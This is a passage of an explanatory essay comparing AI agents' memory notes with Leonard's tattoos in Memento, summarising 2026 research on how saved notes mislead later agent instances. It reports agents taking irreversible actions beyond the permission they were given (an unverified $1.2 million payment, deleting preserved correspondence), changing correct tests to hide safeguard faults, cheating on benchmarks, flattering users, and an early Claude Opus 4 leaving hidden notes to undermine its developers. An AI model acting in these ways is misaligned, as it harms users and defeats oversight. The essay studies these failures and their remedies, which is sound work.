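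Such notes are useful. In Anthropic's internal test of complicated searches, the memory tool combined with automatic clearing of old material improved an agent's performance by 39%, compared with 29% for clearing alone.

Some of the instructions that developers give agents resemble Leonard's methods. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a file with instructions for agents to write things down because files survive a restart and "mental notes" don't. The advice ends with "Text > Brain", which is roughly what Leonard told Teddy over lunch. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a memory file contains instructions for the agent to put itself in the mind of its future self. This helps an honest writer, but Leonard used the same method to work out what would fool him.

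The computer-use agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) labels its notes by type, such as facts, constraints, decisions and corrections. The labels should help the agent find and use the notes it needs. But the next instance can't tell from the label "fact" how the information was found, just as Leonard can't tell from his tattoos.

### A permission that turns into a rule

A note can do harm even if it came from a harmless conversation. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions with and without memory in five Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

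In the main experiment, each agent did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When it asked the user to confirm, the user told it not to bother asking, using one of six phrasings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

The researchers gave this note to a fresh session of the same model, along with a simulated task with much higher stakes. In 200 of these tasks, the details contained a reason to ask the user first. In another 100, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would reveal the problem. The agent had instructions to be careful with risky or irreversible actions. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking. For comparison, other sessions had the full transcript of the chore or no memory at all.

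Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The other models varied a good deal. These are the rates of unsafe action for the five Claude models on 100 tasks from everyday life, where the agent should have asked the user:

| Model | No memory | Full transcript | Its own note |
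|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

In one case, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results and said there was no need to check. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Later instances given this note applied a payment configuration that sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten runs, while instances without it questioned the payment every time. The note also led later instances to cancel a care visit at which a woman received her glaucoma drops, although the son who would be with her had not been trained to give them.

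The agents often broadened the user's permission when they wrote it down. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. Agents also read permissions too broadly. A transcript preserves exactly what the user said and about which chore, so a badly written note can't explain why an agent takes it as a general permission. Transcripts alone raised the unsafe rate to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

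It was also hard to tell from a note how much harm it would do. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. One note by Opus 4.7 recorded that the user had said "you don't need to confirm with me on this" during the deletion of a scheduled job, but it opened with a general instruction not to ask for confirmation on irreversible actions. Later instances with this note deleted eleven years of correspondence protected by a preservation order, without running the check that would have revealed the order.

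Agents carried over other habits in the same way. In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests. They were then given a failing test that was correct, because the fault was in the code for a safeguard such as an access check. They should have left the test alone and reported the fault. Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82% of episodes with its notes, but in only 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts.

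ImpossibleBench measures how often agents cheat by giving them coding tests they can pass only by cheating. Notes from the same chores raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on it from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

Notes can distort feedback too. After users asked for kindness at a bad moment, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users complained about careless praise, Opus 4.7 found non-existent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

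Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, choosing ones to which the notes shouldn't apply. The results therefore show how badly agents can misuse a benign note, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Agents in ordinary use also have many notes from long histories, so any one note might matter less, or the agents might have more notes to misapply.

### Lessons from bad luck

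Those users did give permission, but only for one chore. Agents can also learn something false from their own experience. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether a model that writes down a lesson after bad luck will mislead its next instance.

The experiment used 11 models and 256 invented routine tasks, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Each task offered a choice of two tools that cost the same. According to a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, one had succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%.

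Each trial had three steps:

1. The model read an account of a previous run. Nakayashiki had scripted which tool the agent used and whether it succeeded.
2. The model wrote a lesson from this run. It followed instructions from ReasoningBank, a published method for turning an agent's experience into reusable advice.
3. A fresh instance of the same model saw the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and said which tool it would use first next time. The note was either the lesson or something else for comparison.

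When the better tool had failed by chance, instances that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for instances that read an irrelevant note and 0.4% for those that read a lesson from a successful run. All of them had the log showing which tool was better. A single failure should hardly affect the choice, since if a tool has worked in 204 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 85.0% to 84.6%.

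The lesson had this effect only when instances were also told of the failure. When they read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they chose the worse one 0.2% of the time. A chance success by the worse tool affected their choices much less than a chance failure by the better one. After such a success, instances chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note.

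Some of the 11.6% weren't clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the log didn't indicate whether failures were independent of one another, so an instance might reasonably have suspected that the better tool had just broken. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points in those tasks. It was about 4 points in the tasks whose log indicated that failures were independent, and that effect is harder to excuse because the log gave less reason to suspect a broken tool.

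The models also varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the main comparison. After reading their lessons from a failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7%. Opus 5.5 gave an example of how to avoid the problem when it wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and that the failure didn't show the choice was wrong.

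Nakayashiki also tried a saved note that ordered the reader to use the worse tool and gave no reason. Kimi K3 never obeyed it in 1,024 answers, and Grok 4.7 obeyed four times. But after reading their own lessons from a failure, Kimi K3 chose the worse tool 12.5% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose it 10.5% of the time. The study doesn't establish why. Perhaps a bare order looks suspicious, while a lesson looks like experience and so gets trusted, much as Leonard trusts notes in his own handwriting.

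### Users' claims that become facts

Leonard recorded the killer as a drug dealer in Fact 5 because a man on the telephone suggested it. Personal AI assistants can make the same kind of note. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user tells an assistant something dubious and the assistant saves it.

Each of the 1,600 tasks began with a chat in which the user made a claim over five messages. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. The assistant could carry the claim forward only in notes it had chosen to write. The researchers ran the tasks on 16 models, each with two open-source agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

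Another model judged the answers. The main measure, the failure rate, is an average over four ways an answer could rely on the claim, such as siding with the user or treating the claim as fact.

The failure rate was 68.1% when the assistant had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The rate was well above zero even without a saved claim because a model may still lean towards the user's view when it answers the new questions. The assistants chose what to save, so part of the gap could have come from the kinds of claim they chose. But on the same task, runs that saved the claim still had a failure rate 28.4 percentage points higher than runs that didn't, so the notes probably account for most of the gap.

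In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and praised Sentimental Archiving, a method of cataloguing and keeping everything. The assistant noted this as the user's preference. In the next chat, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client and didn't mention the method. The assistant told the client to catalogue every item.

In 38.8% of runs, the assistants saved a claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact. In 25%, they left out who had said it. The way the user presented a claim also strongly affected what they saved. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims presented as a procedure to follow and only 7% of those presented as a personal opinion.

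Newer models did better in both chats. The latest versions in four model families challenged users more and saved less. Their failure rate was 16.8% without a saved claim, but still 40.8% with one. Saving the claim also raised the failure rate when the new questions were about an entirely different subject, from 17.8% to 43.4%.

### Has a model steered its later instances on purpose?

Nothing in these experiments suggests that an agent meant to mislead its reader. Unlike Leonard in scene A, an assistant that records a user's odd opinion about clutter has no plan to mislead, but its reader may end up just as wrong.

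*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes a May 2025 report that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions, though the attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

In the same system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic explains that the model was told in most of the tests to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that this early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the version it released. Based on similar scenarios, it believed the released version behaved much like other models, and it found no evidence of coherent hidden goals.

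Anthropic's later statements are about dangerous goals in general rather than notes. In April 2026, it said it did not believe that Claude Mythos Preview had coherent goals of a dangerous kind, though it had seen that the model was willing to misbehave to complete tasks. In a later system card, covering Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. These judgements give some reason to doubt that current Claude models are planning ahead against their developers, but they don't rule out that a model might write a misleading note to complete a particular task.

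A note written to mislead a later instance would be hard to recognise just by reading it. The audience recognises Fact 6 as a trick only because it has watched scene A. For an agent, the transcript of the session in which it wrote the note could serve the same purpose, so developers who want to detect such notes should keep the transcripts too.

### How far agents resemble Leonard

A new instance is in much the same position as Leonard after a reset. Neither remembers writing the notes or can ask the writer what they meant. Both still have a lot of older knowledge, Leonard from his life before the injury and the model from its training.

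An agent loses more at a reset than Leonard does, since his moods and habits can survive one. Claude looks in its memory folder because Anthropic instructs every new instance that has the tool to do so, not because earlier sessions have taught it the habit.

The agents can also be like Leonard in readily relying on a note over better evidence. Leonard ignores Teddy's plea to look in the basement, and some of Nakayashiki's instances followed a lesson from one unlucky run even though they had the full log. The instances' mistake is in one way odder, because Leonard had a reason to distrust Teddy and they had no reason to distrust the log.

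AI agents' notes most closely resemble Leonard's in how they handle reasons. Like Leonard, the assistants that Mao and colleagues tested often didn't record where a claim had come from. *Neither Layer Alone* (2026) proposes that when an agent saves an intention, it should also save why the intention remains valid, what it depends on, and how a person or a later model can revise it. Leonard's instruction to kill John G includes none of these. However, the note that led to the deleted correspondence did include its reason, and the reader still applied the note to the wrong thing. A reader has to use the reason to work out where the note stops applying.

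The clearest difference between the agents and Leonard is that, in nearly all of these cases, the agents had no truth to conceal. Sonnet 4.6 wasn't hiding anything when it turned permission to delete a file into a general rule, a mistake more like Leonard's change to Fact 5. The agents' notes are therefore less sinister than scene A, but not necessarily safer, since an honest writer gives the reader even less reason to be suspicious.

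Leonard's notes also have only one intended reader at a time. Claude Code keeps one folder of notes for each code repository, and all working copies of that repository on the same machine share it. Several instances can read the same bad note at once and make the same mistake in several places. But any one of them might also discover the error and correct the file for the rest. Leonard has no other reader relying on Fact 6 who could discover that it is wrong before he acts on it.

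An agent's habits of trust come from its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which every instance of the model shares. This helps explain why Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 could behave so differently after the same kind of chore. Developers can train a new model to handle notes better, an option Leonard doesn't have. But shared weights are a drawback when one instance has to check another's work. A second instance asked about a doubtful note may repeat the first one's mistake, as Leonard might if he were asked again fifteen minutes later.

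Finally, people can check an agent's notes. Claude Code's are plain text files that the user can read, edit or delete. The developer's software carries out each change to the memory tool's files, so it could keep a copy of anything the agent deletes, a protection Leonard's photographs lacked. An agent's user normally has good reason to want its notes to be right, whereas most people who see Leonard's records want something from him. But a busy user may never open the folder, and reading the files isn't enough, given how much harm the narrow-looking notes did. Liang and colleagues recommend testing what agents do with their notes as well as checking what the notes contain.

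### What reduces the harm

An obvious remedy is to give the next instance the raw evidence along with the note. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a complete log of what it has done and seen. The agent's working notes list the log entries worth reopening, so that a later instance can look at the originals.

The experiments suggest that raw evidence reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. Agents with a full transcript usually did less harm than agents with a note. For Sonnet 4.6 on everyday tasks, the harm rate was 34% with a transcript and 79% with a note. But when the task was to apply a batch of decisions, some models did about as much harm with transcripts as with notes. Nakayashiki's readers didn't even have to open a link to see the log.

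Changing how agents write their lessons worked better in that study. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge a decision by what it knew before the outcome, which lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. ReasoningBank normally uses one set of instructions after a success and another after a failure. Replacing them with a single set, which also allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. The improvement didn't reach every model. Mistral Large 4 chose the worse tool 16.9% of the time with the original instructions, 18.4% with the extra sentences and 15.2% with the single set.

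An agent could also check a note for consistency before saving it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found that such a check favoured false entries when they outnumbered the true ones. They also found that marking where entries came from helped only if the marks reliably indicated which entries were true, and that supplying verified facts early mattered more than supplying a larger share of them.

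Fact 6 would have passed a consistency check, because it fits Leonard's other tattoos. A label naming the writer wouldn't have exposed it either.

Mao and colleagues used one model, MiniMax-M3, to compare ways of dealing with a claim that a user has already made. Under Hermes-Agent, the model's failure rate on questions about the same subject was 36.3% with no correction. The rate was 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation and 30.3% when the user asked the assistant to correct or delete the saved note. It was lowest, at 27.8%, when the researchers told the assistant to treat all its notes as unverified. The pattern was the same under OpenClaw.

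Asking the assistant to correct the note helped, perhaps because it toned down some of the saved claims, even though about three-quarters of them stayed in the files. Firmly telling the assistant beforehand not to save the claim worked about as well, while a mild warning did much less. Under Hermes-Agent, the firm instruction cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2% and the overall failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%, roughly the rate for runs that saved nothing.

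Treating every note as unverified produced the lowest failure rate, but it may also make the notes less useful. A user who prefers short emails, for example, doesn't want to confirm this every day. Mao and colleagues leave it to later work to test how much helpful personalisation would survive such precautions. Liang and colleagues suggest a more selective approach, which they haven't yet tested. When the stakes are high, an agent would treat a remembered preference as evidence rather than an instruction, and ask the user before relying on an old permission to do something irreversible.

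It also seems to matter when the agent consults its notes. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) found that a saved preference for short answers made all five models tested leave out critical information more often. In four of them, having the model list what the user must know, and only then look at the saved preferences, worked better than telling it not to omit anything important.

Developers can also block some actions regardless of what an agent's notes contain. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that Claude treats its memory files as context and won't necessarily obey them. For actions that must be blocked whatever Claude decides, the guide recommends a separate program that runs before the agent's tool does. A block on payments to unverified accounts would have stopped the $1.2 million transfer however the agent had read its note. But someone has to anticipate each dangerous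 action, and few people would think to add a rule about cancelling a visit for eye drops.
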